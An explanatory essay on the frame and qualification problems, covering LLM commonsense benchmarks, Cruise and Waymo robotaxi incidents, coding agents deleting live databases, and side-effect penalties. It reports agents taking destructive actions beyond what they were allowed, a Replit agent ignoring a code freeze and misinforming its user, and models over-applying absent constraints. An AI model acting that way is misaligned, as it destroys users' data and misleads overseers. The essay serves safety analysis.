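The constraint had some effect. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's score was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. These scores are natural log-odds, so changing the errand from coffee to the car wash cut the odds in favour of walking from about 4,400 to 1 to about 130 to 1. But the model still chose to walk. It treated the need for the car as something a short enough distance could outweigh.

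GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that got the car wash right at every distance, had the same kind of curve. Its odds favoured walking by only about 2.5 to 1 for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to change the answer. Its success did not hold in Opper's test, where models wrote out their reasoning and GPT-OSS-120B chose to drive in only one of ten runs.

These sweeps measure the answer a model gives before writing any reasoning, so they provide little evidence about models that reason at length first. Li and colleagues also couldn't run them on commercial models that return only text.

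### Taking the constraint away

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may have recognised that the car has to be there, or it may just tend to recommend driving. One way to tell is to ask the model whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. If it recognises when the car is needed, it should now recommend walking.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark called CORE-100 from 100 pairs like this. In the "active" version of each pair, a hidden constraint applies. In the "removed" version, a change of at most a few words removes the constraint. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action and the small change reversed it. In July 2026, they tested ten models on the pairs, asking each question seven times.

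Call the action that respects the constraint C. In the car wash example, C is driving. Let p_A be the probability that the model chooses C in the active version, and p_R the probability that it chooses C in the removed version. Then:

selectivity = p_A − p_R

Over-activation means acting as if a hidden constraint applied when it does not, so its rate is p_R. A model that always drives has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0 even though it answers every active question correctly. A model that always answers correctly has a selectivity of 1.

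Claude Opus 4.6 chose C in every active question, but also in 18.4 percent of the removed ones. GPT-5.4 chose it in 91.6 percent of the active questions and 30.6 percent of the removed ones. Their selectivities are:

Claude Opus 4.6: 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816

GPT-5.4: 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610

| | Chose C when the constraint applied | Chose C when it did not (over-activation) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
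| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

An ordinary benchmark contains only questions where the constraint is present, so it would rank Claude Opus 4.6 first with a perfect score. When versions with the constraint removed are included, the model scores 100 percent on the first kind and 81.6 percent on the second, and its average of 90.8 percent puts it fourth. All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a present one, so a test without the removed versions would overrate all of them.

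Li and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that nine of the ten models are less selective than people. The same people's ratings determined which pairs went into the benchmark, which makes the human score look better than it would on new questions. With only 100 scenarios, the 95 percent confidence intervals of the top four models all include the human score. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout are clearly worse.

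### When something has to come along

The constraints in CORE-100 are of five kinds, and one of them causes most of the misses. These figures average over the ten models:

| Kind of constraint | Example | Chose C when it applied | Chose C when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa | 92.3% | 20.6% |
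| Validity | A car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 99.7% | 28.0% |

GPT-5.4 answered only 47 percent of the questions about presence correctly, but made almost no mistakes with the other four kinds when the constraint applied. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model recommended driving only 46 percent of the time.

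The same weakness showed up in the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), an earlier and broader set of 500 questions by Li and colleagues. On average, 14 models scored 61.5 percent on presence constraints and between 82 and 93 percent on the other kinds. HOB also supports the finding about distance, since accuracy rose from 70 to 84 percent as the misleading detail became less striking, for example when the car wash was two miles away instead of 50 metres.

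Li and colleagues don't explain why presence is harder. One possible reason is that people rarely write down that they took the car along, because it's obvious. Another is that spotting the problem requires tracking an object that the bad option doesn't affect. Walking to the car wash doesn't move the car, and non-effects of this kind gave the frame problem its name.

Some models show little or none of this weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every active presence question right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96 percent. These four have nearly solved the car wash problem, at least when they choose between two given answers, although Li and colleagues write that frontier models have not solved it. Exposure to the viral question may have helped them, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, but it can't fully explain their selectivity, because a model that had merely learned to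 say "drive" would do worse on the removed versions.

### Carrying sand in a funnel

Giving a model two options makes its task easier, because one of them is right. A real user may instead ask for help with a plan that can't work at all. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests this with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that each depend on something impossible. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker will need to move 300 kilograms of fine sand with an open funnel, and what the trips will cost, but the sand would run out through the bottom. In another, the user wants to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens. The requests contain six numbers on average, which can lead the model to start calculating.

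A model avoids the trap if it points out the problem and does not work out the plan. The table covers seven of the 12 models.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Pointed out the problem but carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% |
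| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% |

Wu and colleagues selected the requests to cause failure, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. They tested drafts on four strong models, kept those that a model got wrong, and rewrote those that a model handled correctly to make the trap harder to spot. All four models were also among the 12 in the final test, so the ranking isn't neutral either. The scoring is also strict. A response that starts calculating and only later warns the user that the plan is impossible counts as a failure.

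DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model on CORE-100 but avoided only one SaliTrap request in seven. In a third of its responses, it pointed out the problem but still did what the user asked. The two tests are very different, but these results suggest that recognising a violated condition and rejecting a request because of it are separate abilities.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models had the necessary knowledge. They took the cases in which four models had pointed out the problem but carried on, and asked the models, without the surrounding story, whether the impossible thing was possible. The models answered acceptably more than 90 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that models generally have the relevant common sense but fail to use it.

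The evidence for this is narrower than the conclusion, because it comes only from responses that had already mentioned the problem, not from the many that never did. The shorter question is also easier, because someone who asks whether an open funnel can hold sand has already picked out the one fact that matters.

Newer models did somewhat better on SaliTrap, as the pairs of Claude and GPT models in the table show. The newest of these came out in April 2026, and there seem to be no comparable results yet for models released since July. The figures may therefore be out of date.

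### A fix that faded

If models have the knowledge, perhaps the right instruction would make them use it. Jo tested several instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running 20 trials for each with the car wash 100 metres away. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving. Jo then told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before giving its recommendation, a method called STAR that people use to prepare for job interviews. With this instruction, the model recommended driving in 17 of the 20 trials.

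Giving the model more facts helped much less. When Jo instead told the model that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was in the driveway, it recommended driving in six trials. With both STAR and these facts, it recommended driving in 19.

The task step seems to be the important one. In all 17 successful trials with STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the *car* to the car wash, and in the three failures as getting the *person* there. STAR makes the model write down the goal first, without adding any information about cars. The rest of the answer then builds on that text, much as the logic program worked backward from its goal.

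Two weeks later, Jo published a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). This time the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 trials with the same ten-line prompt. Jo then tried STAR within the prompt of a real product, an interview coach called InterviewMate. That prompt was more than 60 lines long and also covered matters such as style, length and the use of exact numbers. With it, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials for one user profile and in six of 20 for another.

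Jo argues that the other instructions, such as "Lead with specifics", made the model answer before it reasoned. One response began "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the four steps and concluded that the user had to drive. This is plausible, since written reasoning can't improve an answer that the model has already given. But the long prompt also differed from the short one in other ways, such as telling the model to play a candidate in a job interview, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of length, order and role. Jo also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so we don't know how much of its perfect score was due to the method.

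Jo also never asked a version of the question in which walking was correct, so an instruction that only made the model more likely to recommend driving would have looked just as successful.

### Instructions that add caution

Li and colleagues used CORE-100 to test whether three kinds of instruction improved the selectivity of four models. They told the models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Of the 12 combinations of model and instruction, only DeepSeek R1 with the instruction to break down the goal showed an improvement that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, a gain of 0.041.

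GPT-5.4 did slightly worse when told to list the necessary conditions, although this instruction seems to address the qualification problem directly. Its answers to the active questions barely changed, while its over-activation rose by about five percentage points. Under a fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable, DeepSeek R1 often answered as if that thing really were unavailable, and its over-activation rose by 31 points.

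A model that grades answers can make the same mistake. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which constraint a pair was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without the constraint as wrong. When they didn't tell it, it graded all 96 correctly.

This casts some doubt on a more encouraging result from SaliTrap. When Wu and colleagues told GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to check first whether the tools and conditions in a request met the task's basic requirements, GLM-5.1's avoidance rate rose from 26 to 57 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13 to 43 percent. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so the test can't show whether the same instruction would also make a model reject reasonable requests.

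### Known but not applied

Unlike the boat program that ignored a missing rowlock, the language models seem to have the knowledge they need. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. With no other instructions, the model corrected itself 95 percent of the time. The question was leading, but the model needed no new facts about cars to answer it.

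*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) looks for knowledge of the constraint inside the models. One test checks whether a simple classifier can tell from a model's internal activity that the constraint applies. Another checks whether the model answers correctly when researchers replace some of that activity with activity from a prompt that states the constraint. The paper concludes that the failure is one of "routing", meaning that the information is present but doesn't control the answer. The replacement test is the more important of the two because a classifier may pick up information that plays no part in a model's decisions.

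The car wash mistake therefore seems to be mainly a failure of relevance. The model has the fact it needs but doesn't give it enough importance, rather like Dennett's first robot, which knew that the bomb was on the wagon. Fodor's argument would predict a slightly different failure, in which a reasoner can't find the relevant belief among all the others. In the distance sweeps, the car's presence did affect the answer, but the model gave it too little weight and treated it as a consideration instead of a requirement.

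Over-activation is the opposite mistake. It resembles McCarthy's puzzle solver, who worried about irrelevant leaks and sea monsters, and the cases in planning tests where models invented preconditions. But an over-activating model may not be responding to any particular condition, since a general preference for the cautious option would produce the same answers.

The sweeps help explain why it is hard to correct one mistake without causing the other. Making a model more inclined to recommend driving lowers both curves. If they drop far enough, the model recommends driving to the car wash from any distance, but it also recommends driving to nearby coffee shops. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that always recommended driving to the car wash, also favoured driving 500 metres for coffee. To become more selective, a model has to give the constraint more weight only when it applies. Most of the instructions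 Li and colleagues tried did not achieve that.

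## Driverless cars: conditions the system did not anticipate

A person can ignore bad advice about a car wash, but a driverless car acts on its own decisions, so when its software overlooks a condition, people may get hurt before anyone can step in. Public records describe in detail such failures at two American companies, Cruise and Waymo.

Their robotaxis run several programs at once. One detects and tracks nearby objects, another predicts where those objects will go, and a third plans the car's path. Developers train some of these programs on data and write others by hand. Only failures in the trained programs are evidence about how learning affects the qualification problem.

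### A pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started to cross on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which also hit her, ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi then started moving again to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

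Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings, and Cruise (2024) released its report with many passages blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined Exponent's timings with those in a law firm's report that Cruise also commissioned. The main events were:

| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the robotaxi hit her | Event |
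|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 19 mph |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| +5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop |
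| +8.8 | It comes to rest |

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision according to what the car had hit and where. It made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but after a side impact, which it rated as less severe, it pulled over to the outermost lane. Just before the crash, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not detect this because of an error in its map. If either the location of the impact or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

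Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, because a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash. But one precondition is that nobody is under the car. The software in effect relied on the location of the impact instead of checking this. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until its software has established where every nearby person is, including anyone underneath the car.

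Part of the failure resembles the frame problem. The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. A rule that a person stays nearby unless there is evidence that she has left would have kept her in the car's model of the scene when the sensors lost her. Koopman's later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), describes the car as having essentially forgotten her. Exponent found that the software's trouble classifying her did not affect the decision to pull over, because it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person. But the software had no similarly cautious default about where that person might be.

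The car eventually stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024) quotes the law firm's explanation that the wheel was spinning on the woman's leg and that the software diagnosed a failed sensor. Without that diagnosis, the car might have gone up to 100 feet. A general wheel check had detected the effect of an obstacle that nobody had listed, though it misidentified the cause.

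### Which parts had learned

Exponent describes Cruise's prediction program as a deep-learning model. While the woman was in the robotaxi's lane, the model predicted that she would leave it before the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that accelerating towards someone in a crosswalk leaves too little time to react to a surprise and probably broke California law. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they would hit each other.

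The car had the information that a crash was likely in the next lane, but its software, like Dennett's first robot, didn't use it.

The decision to pull over probably came from hand-written rules. Exponent describes thresholds, severity levels and a prescribed manoeuvre for each kind of impact, although Cruise redacted most of the details. If people did write those rules, the dragging is a case of the original qualification problem, closer to MYCIN's advice on cholera than to a language model's advice on the car wash. In that case, it is weak evidence that *learned* models have the problem.

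Koopman and Exponent disagree about how much more the car could have done. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but an attentive one would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman points to Exponent's own calculation that braking at the moment she landed in the lane would have avoided the impact. Cruise employees said it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash, using the phrase "insane hypothetical".

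Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the collision detection software in 950 cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025), which reports Cruise's claim that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was after the impact. Cruise had gone out of business by then, so nobody can check on the road how well the update would have handled a different crash.

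### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the bus is ready to go. In the autumn of 2025, robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo began to stop for school buses and then drive past them while children were getting on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of one such incident (Insurance Journal, 2025).

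Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software was designed not to block "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This design caused no known trouble with stopped school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved on to clear the road.

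The instruction to keep out of a bus's way needed an exception for a bus that the car must wait for. This went unnoticed with the older prediction method, which rarely if ever indicated that a car was blocking the bus. Similarly, in McCarthy's river puzzle, a sentence about oars worked until he combined it with one about a larger boat.

Companies often use learned models for prediction, but Waymo does not identify in its filing which parts of its software are learned. Even if the new predictor was a learned model, it was not necessarily inaccurate. A car stopped near a bus may really be in the bus's way, so a more accurate predictor could also have exposed the missing exception.

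Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. School Bus Fleet reports that officials in Texas counted at least 19 illegal passes there, and quotes a letter in which the Austin school district said that five took place after Waymo wrote on 5 November that it had made updates. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have received the update yet, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that school officials counted at least three incidents after the whole fleet had it. According to Government Technology, one of the violations the district described happened while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

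The problem recurred in 2026 for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

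The software update may have worked as intended here, since the car didn't decide on its own to move out of the way. Asking a person was meant to cover cases the software couldn't settle, but this works only if the person answers correctly. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus on 12 January. Austin's school district reported another incident two days later.

### When the traffic lights went out

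On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak and that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many signals out, these requests piled up, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited for an answer.

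This can happen quickly. Suppose ten assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. If the cars send 1,000 requests an hour, there is hardly any wait. If they send 1,500, the backlog grows by 300 every hour, and after an hour a car that sends a new request waits 15 minutes. Each car is doing what worked in smaller outages, but the method has the precondition that not too many other cars are asking at the same time, and no single car can check this.

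Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It paused its service during the outage, and afterwards began giving the cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for firefighters and police.

Koopman's advice after the Cruise crash was closer to the opposite. He wanted the car to wait for a remote assistant before moving, and he suspected that Cruise had made its cars move so quickly partly because people had complained about stranded robotaxis blocking the streets. Both recommendations may be right in their own situations. Stopping also has preconditions, because a car that stops in the road may block an ambulance, whereas a logic program can withdraw a conclusion and do nothing without causing harm.

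### How often something new turns up

If learning relocates the qualification problem into the training data, a developer would like to know how much the data leave out. There is a way to estimate this without listing what is missing. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort n recorded events into kinds, and let N₁ be the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is:

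chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

Suppose a fleet of cars has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 300 kinds of event occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 300 / 10,000, or 3 percent, because 300 of the 10,000 recorded events would have been of a new kind if they had come last.

This quantifies the catch-all possibility, "something else goes wrong", in the probabilistic reply to McCarthy. Cyc's builders hoped for a low figure of the same kind when they predicted that later encyclopedia articles would need few new hand-written entries.

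How quickly the chance falls depends on how the rare kinds are distributed. If there are only 1,000 kinds of event and all are equally common, the chance that the next one is new after 10,000 events is:

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005 percent

In this world, the fleet has almost certainly met nearly everything. Now suppose instead that the kinds never run out, and that the k-th most common kind has probability c/k², where c is about 0.61 so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is a heavy tail, meaning that the rare kinds together keep a substantial share of the probability. After n events, the fleet has probably met most kinds with a probability above 1/n and missed most of the rest. The boundary is where:

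c/k² = 1/n, so k = √(cn)

The kinds of event beyond this point have a combined probability of about c/k, or √(c/n), which is roughly the chance that the next event is of a new kind. That chance is about 0.8 percent after 10,000 events and about 0.08 percent after a million, so giving the fleet a hundred times as much data reduces it only tenfold.

If a fleet drives a hundred times as far each week, and a new kind of event is a tenth as likely on any given mile, the fleet will meet ten times as many new kinds of event per week. A company can therefore improve its cars steadily and still appear in the news more often.

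Real traffic may have a lighter or heavier tail than the distribution assumed here. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of event. Cruise's chief executive called the October crash an "edge case", but The Autopian replied that drivers hit pedestrians every day. A collision with a pedestrian is a familiar kind of event, but a car in the next lane throwing a pedestrian under the driverless car may well have been a new one.

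A new kind of event doesn't have to cause a failure, because a learned model may generalise from similar ones. Familiar events can also cause failures. Waymo's cars, for example, got worse at dealing with stopped school buses after a software change, so gaps in the data can't be the whole explanation.

### What a clean record can prove

When developers test whether a rare failure still happens, driving a long way without one gives only an upper limit on its rate. After n independent trials without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when p is 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

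Cruise estimated that, before the update, its cars might have had another crash this dangerous once every 10 to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. If each mile is treated as a trial, a company would need to drive 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out the higher rate and 300 million to rule out the lower one. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025. If the lower rate is right, a fleet has a 90 percent chance of driving 10 million miles without this kind of crash, which would leave its developers with no example to learn from.

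Each software change weakens the evidence further, because miles driven with the old version may be a poor guide to how the new one drives. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles before the August release that caused the trouble with school buses.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but the 7,000 dark signals in San Francisco all belonged to the same outage. They may count as thousands of trials of a car crossing a dark intersection, but as roughly one trial of the fleet coping with a citywide power failure.

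### Safer than people on average

None of this means that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said when the recall was announced that the company's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, or about one-twelfth as many over the same distance.

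A comparison like this sets crashes per mile against a human benchmark. For it to be fair, the human drivers should be using similar streets at similar times. People also don't report every minor crash, which makes them look safer than they are, while robotaxi companies can keep their cars out of difficult places and weather. The figure comes from Waymo, which has an interest in the result.

The small number of crashes leaves some uncertainty. If there were five crashes against an expected 60, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about fivefold to 37-fold. Even a fivefold reduction would be a large improvement. Evidence about deaths accumulates much more slowly. Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its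 death rate was lower.

A brittle system can still be safer than the people it replaces if it avoids enough ordinary crashes to outweigh the strange ones it causes. Robotaxis don't get drunk or text while driving. For a city deciding whether to allow them, the overall rate of injuries seems more important than whether a person would have made the same mistakes.

But a good average safety record can hide a fault that is easy to fix. Koopman recounts that Cruise's chief executive cited the cars' overall safety record when he decided to keep the fleet on the road after the October crash. Crash rates also wouldn't have revealed Waymo's trouble with school buses, because none of the incidents in its recall report led to a collision.

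### Rare events in a simulator

Developers can rebuild a rare event in a simulator, change the details and run it as often as they like. Starting from the Cruise crash, they could vary the pedestrian's position, the Nissan's speed and the angle at which she falls. Ten values for each would make 1,000 different crashes. Collecting these on real streets would take billions of miles if each happened once in several million miles or less often.

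This weakens the argument from heavy tails, because the developer can choose which events the system sees instead of relying on how often they occur. A simulator can also produce events that nobody thought of. If it models how bodies and cars move, a simulated car can throw a pedestrian into the next lane even if nobody wrote that possibility into the simulator.

A simulator therefore needs a list of what can be present and how those things behave, but not a list of everything that can happen. To reproduce the Cruise crash, it would have to represent the space under the car, the laser sensors' blind spots near the bumper and the error in the map. If it removed pedestrians from the scene once a car had hit them, as a simpler simulator might, every simulated car could pull over safely.

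If the simulator were learned from recorded driving, people would not have to specify these conditions by hand, but the recordings would also have gaps. A model that was never trained on an example of a person under a car might still correctly predict what the sensors would detect, or it might generate a convincing scene in which the person has disappeared. Its developers would need an independent way to tell which had happened.

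A simulation can also miss failures because of what it leaves out. Simulating one car at one dark intersection a million times would not have revealed the backlog in San Francisco, which required a whole fleet and a limited number of assistants. A simulation in which remote assistants always answer correctly would not have predicted what happened in Austin on 12 January.

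## A coding agent that deletes live data: unstated conditions and side effects

Like a driverless car, a coding agent acts on its own decisions. It is a language model connected to tools for reading files, running commands and using other companies' online services. According to the AI Incident Database, on 24 April 2026 one of these agents deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The founder of PocketOS and the company that hosted the database each published an account.

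### Nine seconds at PocketOS

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder Jer Crane's account of the incident. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, it found that a credential didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.

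The agent needed an access token for this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent one command, and Railway's server immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database that customers were using. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The deletion had many indirect effects, which makes it an example of the ramification problem. Deleting the volume also deleted the backups, just as pulling out the wagon in Dennett's story also brought out the bomb. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the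 restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

Tom's Hardware quotes Crane as writing on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a command sent directly to the server took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to direct commands.

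### What nobody had stated

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whatever produced the command. But the two published accounts leave little doubt that the deletion would have been safe only if production didn't depend on the volume, and that production did depend on it.

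The request apparently didn't mention this condition or the token's ability to delete volumes, which Crane says he didn't know about. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but the agent wrote that it hadn't read the documentation on how volumes work across environments. These conditions illustrate the qualification problem because the person making the request had no reason to think of them.

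The agent also had written rules, and it quoted one against guessing in its explanation. If it did guess, it broke a stated instruction, which is a different kind of failure. Another rule prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. Whoever wrote the rule had in effect listed some dangerous commands and left out the one the agent used, though most people would see that the rule's purpose applied to it too.

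In July 2025, an agent made by Replit more clearly ignored an instruction when it deleted live data during a "code freeze", a period when it was not supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it manually. Stating more conditions wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the agent had already been told not to change anything.

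Similar reports have continued. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. These reports show that such failures happen, but not how often.

### What ought to stay the same

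Even if the agent had correctly predicted that its command would erase the reservations, it would still have needed a reason not to send it. A request to fix something in staging doesn't mention reservations.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this difficulty with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out an electrical socket, and listing every kind of damage may not be feasible. The paper calls such damage a negative side effect, and a footnote says the problem "seems related to the frame problem".

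The designer here has to state what an action ought to leave unchanged, whereas in the original frame problem the designer has to state what it does leave unchanged. If a robot's world has 50 fluents and its goal covers only one, the designer may need to specify the values of the other 49.

In STRIPS, a fact that an action's description leaves out stays the same, but a robot can change, without penalty, any fact that the designer leaves out of its reward. The designer could add a rule against changing anything the goal doesn't mention, but every action has trivial effects, such as wear on the robot's wheels, so a robot that strictly followed this rule could never move. The robot needs some measure of which changes matter.

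A good measure would still depend on good predictions. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that any model of a complex real setting is inevitably incomplete, whether people wrote it or a machine learned it.

### A penalty for side effects

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, a method that doesn't require a list of side effects. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many different goals will tend to avoid breaking it.

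The designer gives the agent n auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but uses to measure its impact. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward it could expect for goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. Let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then:

penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

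score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the reward for the main task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, partly so that an agent can't avoid it by disabling its own off switch, which would increase its ability to pursue almost any goal.

This example is loosely based on PocketOS, but the numbers are invented. The table shows how well the agent could pursue three auxiliary goals after each action.

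| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Delete the volume | Correct the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up reservations | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Restore a backup | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Run tests in staging | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The scale is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. Deleting the volume has a penalty of 10 + 6 + 1 = 17, and correcting the credential has a penalty of 1. Suppose deletion earns a reward of 1 because it is quicker, while correcting the credential earns 0.9. With λ = 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, the scores are:

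Delete: 1 − 0.67 × 17/20 ≈ 0.43

Correct: 0.9 − 0.67 × 1/20 ≈ 0.87

The penalty makes the agent correct the credential instead of deleting the volume. The auxiliary goals in this example were chosen to include reservations, but Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough in their small test worlds.

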